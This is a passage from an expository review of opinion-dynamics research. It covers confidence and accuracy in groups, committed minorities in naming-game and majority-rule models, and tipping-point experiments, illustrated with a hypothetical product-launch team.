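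The two results concern different kinds of agents and different choices. Moussaïd's neutral agents have opinions scattered at random along a numerical scale, and they learn how confident each partner is. Uninformed fish have no preference and can see which way their neighbours are swimming, but the neighbours can't report how confident they are. When there are only two options, every undecided individual who follows the others adds to one side, whereas on a long scale most random answers support neither side.

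*Consensus decision making on a complete graph* (2024) analyses a later model by Hartnett and colleagues with the same elements as the fish studies. Agents choose between two options. Informed agents are biased towards one option, and uninformed agents have no bias. All agents respond nonlinearly to the opinions around them, and if this response is steep enough, even a slight local majority can win over most of the undecided.

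Whether a confident minority prevails can depend on what undecided people respond to. Suppose four agents feel strongly about one option, six feel mildly about the other, and strong feelings count double. The minority wins by 8 to 6. Now add 20 undecided agents, each of whom counts once after choosing a side. If they follow the larger group, they join the six, and the majority wins by 26 to 8. If they follow the side with the greater total weight, they join the four, and the minority wins by 28 to 6. People in a meeting can notice both how many others hold a view and how confident they sound, so undecided people could tip the outcome either way.

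Undecided agents may also just slow things down. In the model in *Stabilizing Role of Uninformed Participants in Collective Decision Making* (Colombo, Eyrea Irazú and colleagues, 2026), opinions have inertia, like moving objects, and uninformed agents contribute only friction. When two sets of leaders pull in different directions, the friction damps the group's swings and delays the visible breakdown of a compromise, but it doesn't change how much disagreement a compromise can ultimately survive. The paper studies two dense clusters joined by a sparse bridge, which resembles the two launch meetings, except that the bridge is made of links between pairs of agents rather than a member who belongs to both clusters.

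### Do confident people deserve their influence?

Psychologists call the tendency to follow confident people the confidence heuristic. *Does interaction matter?* describes it as judging how reliable information is by how confidently someone expresses it. This would serve a group well if confident people were usually right.

In Moussaïd's first experiment, where nobody saw anyone else's answer, confidence and error were almost uncorrelated (−0.03). The exception was the top of the scale, where answers with a confidence of 6 were within 30% of the truth 80% of the time, compared with 61% at a confidence of 5 and 47% at 4. Once participants had seen someone else's answer, high confidence became a poorer guide to accuracy, because people had grown surer when others agreed with them. If D sounds certain in the second meeting, E can't tell whether D knew the answer all along or has just spent an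 hour with people who agree.

Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues (2010) found in *Optimally interacting minds* that shared confidence can still be useful to pairs of people. Each partner judged which of two brief displays contained a faint target, and the partners talked it over if they disagreed. Partners who were similarly good at seeing the target did better together than the better of them did alone, even when nobody told them whether they had been right. The benefit disappeared when they could share only their choices.

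The results fitted a model in which partners tell each other nothing except how sure they are on each trial:

pair's sensitivity = (s_1 + s_2) / √2

Here s_1 and s_2 measure how well each partner can tell the displays apart. Two equally good partners gain 41%. If one partner is only 40% as sensitive as the other, the pair does about 1% worse than the better partner alone, and a larger difference increases the loss. Bahrami and colleagues tested this by secretly adding noise to one partner's display. Most pairs in which one partner was less than 40% as sensitive as the other did worse than their better member. A partner with a poor view can feel just as sure as one with a good view, so a pair can't judge whom to trust from confidence alone.

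Koriat (2012), in *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?*, showed that the benefit doesn't require a conversation. Thirty-eight people did the same task individually. Koriat then matched them into 19 virtual pairs and took the more confident member's answer on each trial. These answers were right 69.9% of the time, compared with 67.8% for the better member of each pair. Taking the most confident answer from three people raised the figure to 71.9%.

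Koriat then tested questions that most people get wrong. When participants compared the lengths of lines or the areas of shapes, the more confident answer was right only 19.9% of the time. The better member of each pair scored 26.6% alone, and the less confident answer was right 31.9% of the time. Similarly, when two people disagree about whether Canberra or Sydney is the capital of Australia, the more confident one is more likely to be wrong.

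Koriat concludes that people's confidence in an answer tracks its popularity rather than its accuracy. Koriat proposes that people answer by sampling clues from memory and feel sure when those clues support the same answer. Since people share most of their clues, the clues that make an answer popular also make the people who choose it confident. Common knowledge is usually right, so confidence usually looks like a sign of accuracy.

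If confidence usually accompanies the popular answer, a dissenter who is much surer than everyone else should be fairly uncommon. A group that follows its most confident members will then mostly end up with the answer its majority held at the start. Moussaïd's contest is an exception because all the high confidence is on the minority's side.

Koriat's pairs never met, so Koriat had to assume that the more confident person would have dominated a real discussion. *How trait confidence and communication shape dyadic decision outcomes and confidence matching* concludes from the research on pairs that people keep relying on confidence when it misleads them. It also describes Bang and colleagues' proposal that partners negotiate their influence by matching each other's confidence. If so, a very confident partner's advantage may shrink as the two get used to each other.

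### Expertise and confidence in teams of four

In real teams, members can also learn who tends to be right. Askarisichani, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Expertise and confidence explain how social influence evolves along intellective tasks*, gave 31 teams of four the same 45 trivia questions. Members first answered alone, then saw one another's answers, agreed on a team answer by text chat and immediately learned the correct one. After every five questions, each member divided 100 chips among all four members, including themselves, to show how much each person had influenced their answers. The chip counts are estimates of the weights w_ij in the DeGroot model, as the members perceived them.

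On average, members divided their chips fairly evenly and kept slightly more than a quarter for themselves. But in about 74% of teams, all four members eventually gave the most influence to the same person. The share members received from their teammates correlated more strongly with how often they answered correctly on their own (0.35) than with the share they kept for themselves (0.22). Accuracy also had the larger effect in a regression that included both.

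Askarisichani and colleagues measure confidence by the chips that members kept. This is a self-weight, which is closer to stubbornness than to expressed confidence. Still, the result suggests that people who trust their own judgement more also get more weight from others. These two advantages reinforced each other in the averaging model.

In the round-by-round data, a member's confidence, measured by self-weight, seemed to affect teammates' ratings slightly sooner than expertise did, but expertise had the more widespread effect when the analysis looked two rounds back. This is weak evidence about timing because there were only nine rounds per person. Less accurate members also spread their chips more evenly, so those who would have gained most from following an expert may have been the worst at recognising one.

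None of these teams shared members, and an expert known to one team would have had to prove their expertise again in another. The teams also learned the right answer after every question, which made it easier than usual to identify their experts. Askarisichani and colleagues expect people to rely more on confidence when they get no feedback or when a question has no right answer. The launch team has no feedback when it votes, because no one can know yet whether A was right.

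## How many committed members it takes to overturn a majority

In Moussaïd's simulations, the opinion of experts, who rarely changed their answers, prevailed once they made up about 15% of the population. The best-known estimate for agents who never change their answers is about 10%. It comes from the naming game, in which agents talk in random pairs until they all agree on a word or opinion.

### The two-word naming game

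In the version with two opinions, an agent's memory holds one opinion or both. The agent has no level of confidence and doesn't count how often it has heard each opinion. In each conversation, a random speaker voices an opinion from its memory, choosing at random if it has both. If the listener already has that opinion, the conversation succeeds and both agents keep only that opinion. Otherwise, the conversation fails, the listener adds the opinion to its memory, and the speaker's memory doesn't change.

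Suppose that any two of the seven people on the launch team can talk in private. A is committed to postponing, and the other six start with only "launch" in memory. The first five conversations might go like this:

| Speaker and listener | Opinion voiced | Outcome | Memory afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | Postpone | Failure | B has both |
| B to C | Postpone (by chance) | Failure | B and C have both |
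| C to B | Postpone (by chance) | Success | B and C have only "postpone" |
| E to B | Launch | Failure | B has both |
| B to F | Launch (by chance) | Success | B and F have only "launch" |

A has spoken only once, but C now favours postponing without ever having talked to A. B passed the idea to C and has already gone back to the majority.

### Why the majority collapses near 10%

Xie, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2011), in *Social consensus through the influence of committed minorities*, studied what happens when a fraction p of a large population is committed to one opinion and everyone else starts with the other. They used mean-field equations, which assume that anyone can meet anyone and track only the share of agents in each state. Let x be the share of uncommitted agents with only "postpone" in memory, y the share with only "launch" and m the share with both. Then

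dx/dt = −xy + m² + mx + 1.5pm

dy/dt = −xy + m² + my − py

The term xy covers meetings between supporters of opposite opinions, which leave the listener with both. When two agents who each have both opinions meet, they always agree, settling on each opinion half the time, so m² appears in both equations. The last terms describe the effect of the committed agents, who turn launch supporters into agents with both opinions (py) and convert agents who already have both to "postpone" (1.5pm). The factor is 1.5 because an agent with both opinions converts whenever a committed agent speaks to it, and half the time when it speaks to a committed agent.

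To find where the population can settle, set both rates to zero. Let z = y + m, the share of agents who still have "launch" in memory at all. The second equation then reduces to y = z², and the first becomes a cubic equation in z. Solved for p, it gives

p = 2(1 − z)(z² + z − 1) / (1 + z)

This is the fraction p of committed agents that a population with a given z can hold in balance. It rises from zero at z = 1, when everyone supports launching, to a maximum of 0.098 at z ≈ 0.81, and is back at zero by z ≈ 0.62. Any p below the maximum therefore has two balance points. With 5% committed, the stable point has 89% of the population favouring only "launch", about 5.5% holding both opinions and under 1% converted. It is stable because the few agents with both opinions mostly meet launch supporters, who win them back. The unstable point has only 45% favouring just "launch". If chance pushes the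 population past it, agents with both opinions meet one another, converts and committed agents often enough for the minority to win.

As p grows, the two points move towards each other and merge at 9.8%. Above that threshold, the only stable outcome is complete conversion, where z = 0. The majority still looks safe at the threshold, since 65% of the population has only "launch" in memory and fewer than 10% are converts.

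In a finite population the minority always wins eventually, because consensus on its opinion is the only state that the agents can't leave. But the time this takes depends heavily on whether the minority is above or below the threshold. Below it, the time grows exponentially with the size of the population, so doubling the population roughly squares the waiting time. The exponent is about three times as large when the minority is two percentage points below the threshold as when it is one point below. Above the threshold, the time grows only with the logarithm of the population, so each doubling adds about the same amount. *Social Influencing and Associated Random Walk Models* (2011) attributes the difference to where the population spends most of its time, which is near the state where the majority survives when the minority is below the threshold, and close to consensus when it is above.

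A alone is 14% of the launch team, but that doesn't put A safely above the threshold, because the threshold is sharp only in large populations. All of these results also assume that agents interact in pairs rather than in overlapping groups. Xie and colleagues did simulate sparser networks, with an average of ten contacts per agent, and found a similar transition at a slightly smaller committed fraction.

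Other changes to the model have larger effects. Mistry, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Committed activists and the reshaping of status-quo social consensus*, let some agents communicate more than others, and found that a minority of highly active committed agents can overturn the majority at about a tenth the size of a randomly chosen one. Shymanski, Springer and Sen (2026), in *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping*, simulated committed agents that move through a network by swapping places with their neighbours. Given enough time, these agents won in most of the configurations, so the speed of the takeover is more useful to measure than whether it happens.

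Xie and colleagues offer little evidence that committed minorities overturn majority opinion in real societies once they reach 10% of the population. They mention that the American civil-rights movement began shortly after African Americans passed 10% of the population, but people can belong to a group without holding an opinion they will never change.

### When commitment can run out

Few people are committed in this absolute sense. Most confident people would presumably give in if they heard enough disagreement and no support. Niu, Doyle and colleagues (2017), in *The impact of variable commitment in the Naming Game on consensus formation*, model this by giving each committed agent a commitment strength w. An agent that hears the opposing opinion w times in a row loses its commitment and becomes an ordinary agent. Permanent commitment is the case where w is infinite. The critical mass closely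 follows the formula

critical mass = 0.098 + 0.3 × 0.815^w

| Commitment strength w | Critical mass | Chance that the next w speakers all disagree, if 80% of speakers do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34% | 80% |
| 2 | 30% | 64% |
| 5 | 21% | 33% |
| 10 | 14% | 11% |
| 20 | 10.3% | 1% |
| Permanent | 9.8% | – |

The last column gives a rough idea of why the formula has this shape. Each further opinion required makes an unbroken run rarer by a constant factor, and the number of extra members the minority needs shrinks in a similar way. An uncommitted minority would follow the same rules as the majority, so it would have to be half of the population to overturn it.

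An agent that holds out against twenty opposing opinions is therefore almost as useful to its side as one that never yields, while one that holds out against only two is not much better than an ordinary agent. If the minority fails to overturn the majority, permanently committed agents still keep their opinion, but agents with a low w lose theirs and the whole population adopts the majority opinion.

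A minority with a few very firm members and many weakly committed ones does worse than one whose members are all moderately firm. Niu and colleagues found that averaging the formula over the members gives a good estimate of the critical mass. If every member has a commitment strength of 10, the critical mass is 14%. If half have a strength of 2 and half have 18, it rises to about 20%, although the average strength is the same, because the weakly committed members soon drop out and leave a smaller minority. A minority also does better if its firmest members have the most contacts, which suggests that on the launch team D's firmness would help more than A's.

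The majority can have committed members too. Niu and colleagues find that if both sides do and neither is much larger, either opinion can take over, depending largely on what the uncommitted agents thought at the start. A minority's critical mass can therefore vary even within one model, since it also depends on how many opponents are equally committed.

### A tipping point among people

*Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018) tested critical mass on 194 people, recruited online and placed in ten separate groups of 20 to 30. In each round, group members met in random pairs, and both partners typed a name for the same picture of a face. Each partner earned 10 cents if the names matched and lost 10 cents if they didn't. Participants saw only their partner's choice and didn't know how many people were in their group.

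Every group soon settled on one name. Confederates then began to enter a different name, such as "Mary", and never stopped. Confederates made up less than 25% of the members in five groups and at least 25% in five others.

In the groups with fewer than 25% confederates, an average of only 6% of the real participants were using the new name by the final round. In the groups with 25% to 27% confederates, between 72% and 100% adopted it, and in the group with 31%, everyone did. One group where the new name failed to take over had only one confederate fewer than a group where it succeeded.

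In the experiment by Centola and colleagues, the largest minority that failed was 21% and the smallest that succeeded was 25%, with none in between. The threshold could therefore lie anywhere in that range, although many people remember it as exactly 25%. The researchers say they don't expect 25% to be a universal value.

### Why the threshold was 25% and not 10%

Overturning the majority among the participants took a much larger minority than the naming game implies. Centola and colleagues attribute this to memory. In their model, an agent remembers the last M names it has heard and says the most frequent one. In the naming game, hearing a new opinion once makes an agent voice it half the time. With a longer memory, hearing "Mary" once among a dozen other names doesn't change which name the agent says.

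Wyse and Foxall (2024), in *Opinion response functions are key to understanding tipping of social conventions*, found a way to calculate the critical mass for this model instead of simulating it. Let C be the committed fraction and r the share of all spoken names that are the new one. The population is in balance if

r = C + (1 − C) Φ(r)

where Φ(r) is the chance that the new name makes up more than half of an agent's memory, plus half the chance of a tie. As Wyse, Foxall and Tyson (2025) explain in *Tipping to Climate Action*, both names coexist below the critical mass, and above it everyone ends up with the minority's.

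A memory of three names is short enough to solve by hand. The chance that at least two of the three are new is 3r² − 2r³, and solving the balance equation for C gives

C = r(1 − 2r) / ((1 − r)(1 + 2r))

As r rises from zero, C climbs to a peak of 1/9, or about 11%, at r = 1/4, and then falls. If the committed minority is larger than this peak, there is no balance point at which the old name survives. The same calculation for a memory of twelve gives a peak of 24.2%. With a memory of one, agents repeat the last name they heard, and any committed minority eventually wins, like the lone anchored agent in the Friedkin–Johnsen model. In simulations by Centola and colleagues, a memory of 100 raised the critical mass to 40%.

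They had chosen a memory of twelve before the experiment, using data from earlier games on the same website, so the threshold near 24% was a real prediction. The model also correctly predicted about 80% of participants' choices, although many of these were probably easy to predict, because most people keep using a name that everyone else uses. The predicted threshold is less precise than 24.2% suggests, because for small groups playing a limited number of rounds, the model predicts a critical mass anywhere between 20% and 30%.

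The participants had no reason to prefer one name to the other. If the new name paid twice as much, a minority of less than 10% would be enough in the model. Centola and colleagues write that a bias towards the old convention would require only a slightly larger minority, but that seems too low if the bias is strong. If the old name paid twice as much, agents would switch only when the new one filled more than two thirds of their memory, and Wyse and Foxall's method gives a critical mass of about 43%.

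### Predicting the threshold from incentives

Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler varied such incentives directly in *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments* (2020 working paper, published in a journal in 2021). They divided 1,020 students into 54 small societies, most with 20 members. In each period, members met in random pairs and chose blue or green. At first everyone earned more from blue, so blue became the norm. Then, one by one, members' payoffs changed until everyone would earn more from green. When a pair chose different colours, each member paid a penalty, which was larger the more people in the society were choosing the other colour.

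Let b be the benefit of choosing the colour one prefers and c the largest possible penalty. If a fraction f of the society already chooses green, the extra penalty that a member can expect for choosing green instead of blue is c(1 − 2f). Switching pays once b exceeds this, which gives

tipping threshold = 0.5 − 0.5 × b/c

With no benefit, half of the society would have to switch first. If the benefit is 40% of the penalty, the threshold falls to 30%. The first people to switch still do so at a loss, but Andreoni and colleagues assume that some will accept this because they expect to speed up the change. They therefore predicted that societies would switch if the threshold was below about 35% and would rarely switch if it was higher.

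| Condition | Tipping threshold | Societies that switched to green |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 43% | 0 of 6 |
| Larger benefit | 30% | 6 of 6 |
| Smaller penalty | 23% | 5 of 6 |
| Members set the penalty themselves | 40% on average | 1 of 6 |
| Baseline with a poll of members' preferences | 43% | 5 of 6 |
| Baseline with public information about preferences | 43% | 4 of 6 |
| Baseline in a smaller society | 43% | 3 of 6 |
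| Baseline with a reward for early adopters | 43% | 3 of 6 |
| Baseline with faster feedback on others' choices | 43% | 1 of 6 |

The model correctly predicted the outcome in 23 of the 24 societies in the first four conditions. Andreoni and colleagues had fitted it partly to the same data, but it did well on societies they left out of the fitting and correctly predicted the outcome in all of Centola's groups.

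The finding about the poll may be the most useful one for a minority. The poll showed members what the others wanted without changing anyone's payoffs, and it had nearly the same effect as lowering the threshold to 23%. Faster feedback did little, probably because it quickly showed people who might have switched first that everyone else was still choosing blue. Those who did switch first were more tolerant of risk and disliked conformity more than others, and most of them would have earned more if everyone had stayed with blue.

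These pioneers were not a committed minority in Xie's sense, since nobody told them to persist. They also had an easier task than A does, because by the later periods most members already preferred green and were waiting for one another. The pioneers only had to change what people expected.

### Conventions and disputes about facts

Participants in all of these experiments earned money by agreeing. Centola's participants had no opinion on whether the face was really Mary's, and once enough partners typed "Mary", they earned more by switching. Someone trying to answer a factual question correctly has no such reason to switch. If a quarter of the group gives one answer, that is some evidence for it, but usually weaker than the evidence against it from the three quarters who give the opposite answer.

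Moscovici's blue-slide experiment shows how large the difference can be. The consistent confederates made up a third of each group, well above Centola's threshold, but fewer than one in ten of the other participants' answers matched theirs. The comparison isn't exact, because Moscovici's groups were small and met only once. Still, nobody paid the participants to match the confederates, and they could see the colour for themselves.

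The coordination game may overstate minorities' influence even for conventions. *Tipping pro-environmental norm diffusion at scale* argues that the game encourages overly optimistic expectations about tipping because it assumes everybody has the same preferences. When preferences differ, a change can stall after winning over the people who were already sympathetic. Xie and colleagues recommend their own model for cases where agents lose little by changing their opinions, or where they want to reach consensus as well as persuade others.

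Estimates from outside the laboratory vary about as much as this would suggest. *Group interactions modulate critical mass dynamics in social convention* (Iacopini, Petri and colleagues, 2021), which extends the naming game to groups larger than two, cites 30% to 40% for changes in gender conventions in corporate leadership, where people have a lot at stake. It cites minorities as small as 0.3% for changes in linguistic norms in English and Spanish. The studies behind these figures used very different methods, so the contrast is only suggestive.

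The launch decision is partly about coordination and partly about fact. The team has to settle on one date, and a lone holdout delays everyone, so agreeing brings some reward. But agreeing to launch won't help if the product isn't ready, and the six who favour launching have their own reasons for thinking it is. A committed quarter of the team might be able to decide the product's name, but probably couldn't convince the others that it has a serious fault.

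## How group size changes a minority's chances

In the naming game, A has to win over only one person at a time, but in the launch meeting A faces B, C and D together, and each of them can see that the other two agree. The physicist Serge Galam models this with a local majority rule. In each round, the whole population splits at random into small groups, and everyone in a group adopts the opinion most of its members held at the start. Each agent is in only one group at a time, so the groups don't overlap, but agents carry their opinions into a new group every round.

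On its own, the rule favours the majority. If a share p of the population wants to postpone, a random group of three has a majority for postponing with probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p). At 45% support, this probability is 42.5%, so support shrinks. In *The role of inflexible minorities in the breaking of democratic opinion dynamics*, Galam and Jacobs (2007) show support in this example falling to 17% after five rounds and to zero after eight.

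### Committed agents in groups of three

Now suppose that a share a of the population is committed to postponing. These agents count towards p, and they vote in their groups like everyone else but never change their opinion. A group of three can have four compositions:

- Three members favour postponing, with probability p³, and nothing changes.
- Two favour it, with probability 3p²(1 − p), and the third joins them.
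- One favours it, with probability 3p(1 − p)². This member gives in unless committed, which has probability a/p. A committed member keeps its opinion but convinces nobody, so a third of the group still favours postponing.
- Nobody favours it, and nothing changes.

The third case contributes 3p(1 − p)² × a/p × 1/3, which simplifies to a(1 − p)². Support in the next round is therefore

p' = p³ + 3p²(1 − p) + a(1 − p)²

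The population is in balance when p' = p. One solution is p = 1, where everyone wants to postpone. Dividing out that solution leaves

a = p(1 − 2p) / (1 − p)

As p rises from zero, the right-hand side climbs to a peak of 3 − 2√2, or about 17.2%, at p ≈ 29%, and then falls. Complete conversion is the only balance point if the committed share is above this peak, but a smaller share allows two others, as in the naming game. Support settles at the lower of these if it starts with the committed agents alone, and has to start above the upper one to reach complete conversion.

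| Committed to postponing | Where support settles, starting from the committed agents alone | Starting support needed to win |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5.3% | 47.2% |
| 10% | 11.5% | 43.5% |
| 15% | 20% | 37.5% |
| 18% | 100% | Any |

With 10% committed, the minority converts only another 1.5% of the population, but with 18% it converts everyone. Just above the threshold, the change is very slow because support stays near the point where the two balance points merged for many rounds. Iterating the equation with 18% committed shows that support takes 33 rounds to pass one half. Galam and Jacobs calculate that 20% committed agents need 15 rounds to reach a majority and six more to convert everyone else. They suggest that 15 rounds might mean many months of public debate, so a minority certain to win eventually could still lose a vote held before then.

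Both sides can have committed agents. If their committed shares are equal and below 25%, the side that starts with more support wins the majority, though it can't convert its committed opponents. If both have more than 25%, the population always ends up evenly split. When 15% are committed to launching, the minority is sure to win a majority if its own committed share is about 5.5 percentage points larger. If its committed share is only two points larger, it needs to start with 47% support.

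Under this rule, agents are more compliant than people seem to be. An uncommitted agent always yields to two opponents, whereas the students in Asch's experiments usually held out against two. Members of the majority yield just as readily when they happen to be outnumbered, which is how a minority of 18% can win.

### Larger groups need larger minorities

Larger groups look more like the whole population, so a minority is less likely to outnumber the majority in them by chance, and fewer groups reach the minority's decision. If 30% of the population wants to postpone, supporters of postponing have a majority in 21.6% of groups of three, 16.3% of groups of five and 12.6% of groups of seven.

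The calculation for groups of five works in the same way. The chance of a majority for postponing is p³(10 − 15p + 6p²). A committed agent ends up in the minority of its group when at most one of the other four members agrees with it, which has probability (1 − p)³(1 + 3p). Balance therefore requires

a = [p − p³(10 − 15p + 6p²)] / [(1 − p)³(1 + 3p)]

Trying values of p gives 21.0% at p = 0.30 and p = 0.32, and just over 21.0% at p = 0.31, so the critical mass is about 21%. *Tipping points in opinion dynamics* (Galam and Cheon, 2019) derives a formula for any group size, which gives about 24% for groups of seven and 25% for groups of nine. The critical mass rises slowly towards 50% as groups get larger, and is still only about a third in groups of 50.

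Giving agents a longer memory raised the critical mass in Centola's model for much the same reason. A larger sample is less likely to overrepresent the minority, whether agents hear twelve opinions in one meeting or remember them from twelve conversations.

Larger groups also protect a majority from random disturbances. *Effect of higher-order interactions on noisy majority-rule dynamics with random group sizes* (Muslim, Park and colleagues, 2026) adds outside influences that sometimes override a group's vote and push all its members to one side or the other. According to the paper's formula, if these influences favour neither side, a majority persists in groups of three as long as they override fewer than a third of the votes. The limit rises to 47% in groups of five and 59% in groups of nine. When group sizes vary, a few unusually large groups strengthen the majority considerably, since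 each can win over many people at once. The model has no committed agents, so it doesn't test how well a majority withstands a determined minority.

### How ties can help a minority

The two launch meetings have four members each, so either could split evenly. In Galam's *Minority Opinion Spreading in Random Geometry*, a tied group keeps the status quo, because people who are collectively in doubt prefer not to change anything. A minority that defends the status quo therefore needs only two members to win a group of four, while its opponents need three.

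If ties always go to postponing, support in the next round is

p' = p⁴ + 4p³(1 − p) + 6p²(1 − p)²

The last term is the chance of a tie. Setting p' = p and dividing out the solutions p = 0 and p = 1 leaves 3p² − 5p + 1 = 0, which gives p = (5 − √13)/6, or about 23%. Any minority above 23% therefore wins, even though none of its members is committed and nobody finds its arguments especially convincing. For example, at 30% support, 35% of groups contain at least two supporters, so support grows.

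Ties become rarer in larger groups, so this advantage shrinks. In groups of six, the minority needs about 35% support. In pairs, any disagreement is a tie, so even the smallest minority eventually wins. If half the people are in pairs each round and the rest in trios, supporters of change can't win even if they start with almost everyone on their side.

Galam also tries a mixture of group sizes. In each round, one fifth of the people are alone, one fifth are in pairs, one fifth are in threes, one fifth are in fours, and the rest are split equally between groups of five and six. A reform then needs more than 74% support to survive discussion. If support starts at 70%, it falls to 51% after five rounds, 27% after seven and zero after eleven, which would take less than two weeks at one discussion a day.

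This result depends heavily on which side wins ties. If ties favoured launching instead, the minority's side would need 77% in groups of four. *Sociophysics* (2008), a review of Galam's models, notes that different mixtures of group sizes can put the tipping point anywhere from 0 to 100%. Committed opponents can also cancel the advantage of winning ties. Galam and Cheon show that a 25% minority that wins every tie in groups of four grows when nobody is committed, but shrinks if 20% of the population is committed to the other side.

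Galam and Cheon credit the model with successful predictions of Britain's vote to leave the European Union, Donald Trump's election in 2016 and France's rejection of the European constitution in 2005. They concede that researchers still lack the tools to measure the shares of committed agents and the bias in ties. Predictions made before a vote are some evidence for the model, but a model whose tipping point can lie anywhere can account for almost any result. The more limited conclusion, that a small bias repeated in many small discussions can overturn a large majority, doesn't depend on those predictions.

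On the launch team, if A were committed, the rule would leave A's first meeting permanently divided three to one, because A alone can't produce a tie and the same four people meet every time. In Galam's model, the minority gains because reshuffling occasionally puts several of its members in the same group.

### The naming game in groups

Galam's groups count votes. Iacopini and colleagues instead extend the naming game to groups of any size. In each round, one group meets and a random member speaks a name from memory to all the others. The group can then settle on that name, which means that all its uncommitted members forget the other one. Two versions of the rule determine when this is possible:

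- Under the unanimity rule, every hearer must already know the name.
- Under the union rule, at least one hearer must already know it.

If the condition holds, the group settles on the name with probability β. A low β represents people who are reluctant to give up other names. If no agreement is possible, hearers who didn't know the name add it to their memory. With two members and β = 1, both versions are the same as the pairwise naming game.

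Suppose A is committed to "postpone", and B, C and D have heard both options. D says "launch". Under the unanimity rule, any committed hearer can stop the group from settling on the other option. A will never have "launch" in memory, so B, C and D continue to remember both options. Under the union rule, it is enough that B knows "launch", so B, C and D forget "postpone".

In a single isolated group of four, A would eventually convert the others under either rule, because A never forgets "postpone", while "launch" disappears for good the first time the others all forget it. With β = 1 and the others starting with only "launch", conversion takes an average of 5.6 rounds under the unanimity rule and 8 under the union rule. One member converting the others this easily is much more plausible when a group is choosing a name than when it is judging whether a product has a fault.

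Large populations are harder to convert, because agents outside A's group keep reintroducing the old name. Even so, the paper reports that a single committed agent in a population of 327 (0.3% of the total) took over in 95% of runs with β = 0.336, though it did not take over with β = 1. The groups came from records of face-to-face contact among high-school students, so many of the groups overlapped.

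### Why reluctance to settle can help the minority

A small minority can do better when the others are slower to change their minds, because agents who are easily won over also return easily to the majority. A new convert mostly meets agents who use the old name, and at β = 1 an agent who knows both names drops the new one after the first such conversation. More reluctant agents remember the new name long enough to pass it on.

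The equations for pairs make this precise. As before, let x be the share of uncommitted agents who know only "postpone", y the share who know only "launch", m the share who know both and p the committed share. Adding β to the naming game's equations and subtracting one from the other gives the rate at which postponing gains on launching:

d(x − y)/dt = ½(3β − 1) m (x − y) + p(y + 1.5βm)

The first term is the leading option's tendency to extend its lead, and the second is the steady push from the committed agents. At β = 1, the first term is m(x − y), which is strongly negative while launching is well ahead and many agents know both names. At β = 1/3, the first term is zero, so the majority has no advantage from its size and even a very weak push can gradually move the whole population. At β = 0.336, the majority's advantage for given m and x − y is only 0.4% of its value at β = 1, so a single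 committed agent among 327 can overcome it.

Below 1/3, the first term changes sign and pulls the population towards an even mixture. Whichever option is ahead then loses support, including the minority's option once it takes the lead. Moderate reluctance therefore helps the minority more than extreme reluctance does. If agents rarely settle on one name, most keep both in memory and neither side wins outright.

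Groups of three shift these values somewhat. Imagine one member who knows both names in a group where the other two know only "launch". One time in three, this member speaks. Half of those times it says "postpone" and two people learn the name, and half the time it says "launch" and forgets "postpone" with probability β. If another member speaks, it also forgets "postpone" with probability β. The expected change in the number of people who know "postpone" is

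⅓(½ × 2 − ½β) − ⅔β = ⅓ − ⅚β

In groups of three, the new name spreads from almost nothing when β is below 2/5, even if nobody is committed to it. In pairs, the threshold is 1/3. Both agreement rules give the same result because the two other members always know "launch" and never know "postpone". The benefit of moderate reluctance therefore doesn't depend on which rule is used.

Iacopini and colleagues suggest that differences in reluctance and group size could explain why estimates of critical mass from real societies vary so much. This is plausible, but when only one agent in 327 is committed, the equations for pairs predict complete conversion only if β is between about 0.33 and 0.34. Chance can widen this range in a small population, and the range is wider for a larger minority. Nobody knows whether people's reluctance to abandon an old convention falls near these values.

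Kim and colleagues find a similar optimum in a model without committed agents. An agent picks one of its groups, samples the opinions of several members and switches only if all the sampled opinions differ from its own. In simulations with overlapping groups, populations that started evenly divided reached consensus fastest when agents sampled an intermediate number of opinions, even though sampling more opinions makes an agent less likely to switch. This result concerns the speed of agreement and gives neither side an advantage, but it is another case in which some resistance to change helps a population reach consensus.

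### Why middling groups are hardest for the minority

Iacopini and colleagues also found that the minority does better in very small or very large groups than in medium-sized ones. In Galam's model, by contrast, the critical mass for groups with an odd number of members keeps rising with group size.

The mechanism is easiest to see with β = 1. Solving the equations for a large, randomly mixed population in which every group has the same size gives these critical masses:

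| Group size | Unanimity rule | Union rule |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9.8% | 9.8% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 7.7% |
| 5 | 12.9% | 4.6% |
| 10 | 10.4% | 1.9% |
| 20 | 7.3% | 0.9% |
| 50 | 4.2% | 0.3% |

Under the unanimity rule, larger groups have two opposite effects. They make it harder to agree on the new name, because every hearer must already know it. At the start, this doesn't hinder agreement on the old name, which all the uncommitted agents know. But larger groups are also more likely to include a committed hearer, who prevents agreement on the old name. If 5% of the population is committed, the chance that at least one hearer is committed is 5% in a pair, 19% in a group of five, 62% in a group of 20 and 92% in a group of 50.

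In groups of around five, the first effect is already strong, while most groups still have no committed hearer. In groups of 50, the majority can hardly ever settle on its own name. Nearly everyone ends up knowing both names, and eventually a group agrees on the only one its committed members will accept.

The union rule removes the first effect. If a group contains two committed agents and one of them speaks, the other already knows the name, so the whole group settles on it at once. Larger groups are more likely to contain two committed agents, and each success spreads the name to more agents, so the critical mass falls steadily as group size increases. The disadvantage of medium-sized groups at β = 1 therefore depends on the unanimity rule, unlike the benefit of moderate reluctance.

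Muslim, NQZ and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction size and dissent tolerance in majority-rule dynamics with collective reversal*, show that an apparent effect of group size can come partly from a rule requiring unanimity. In their model, groups normally adopt their majority's opinion, but a group that agrees completely may switch to the opposite opinion, somewhat like a backlash. When backlash is equally strong against both opinions, it can eliminate the population's majority only if groups have three or four members. Larger groups are too rarely unanimous when the population is evenly divided. Unanimity occurs in 25% of groups of three, but in only 6% of groups of five and 0.2% of groups of ten. If groups with a few dissenters can also switch, backlash can eliminate the population's majority with larger groups too.

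Whether A should prefer a larger meeting depends on how the meeting makes decisions. If it votes, a larger meeting is worse for A, because the majority in the population will usually be the majority in the meeting too. If it needs everyone's consent, A can block the majority's choice, and a very large meeting may include many others who could do the same. If hearing one person agree with the speaker is enough to persuade everyone, large meetings are best for a small minority, but few people give up a firm opinion that easily.

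Real meetings probably combine these rules. Asch's experiments suggest that a single ally can matter far more than a count of votes would imply, which supports the union rule. But the ally in those experiments helped a person resist the majority and didn't convert anyone in it.

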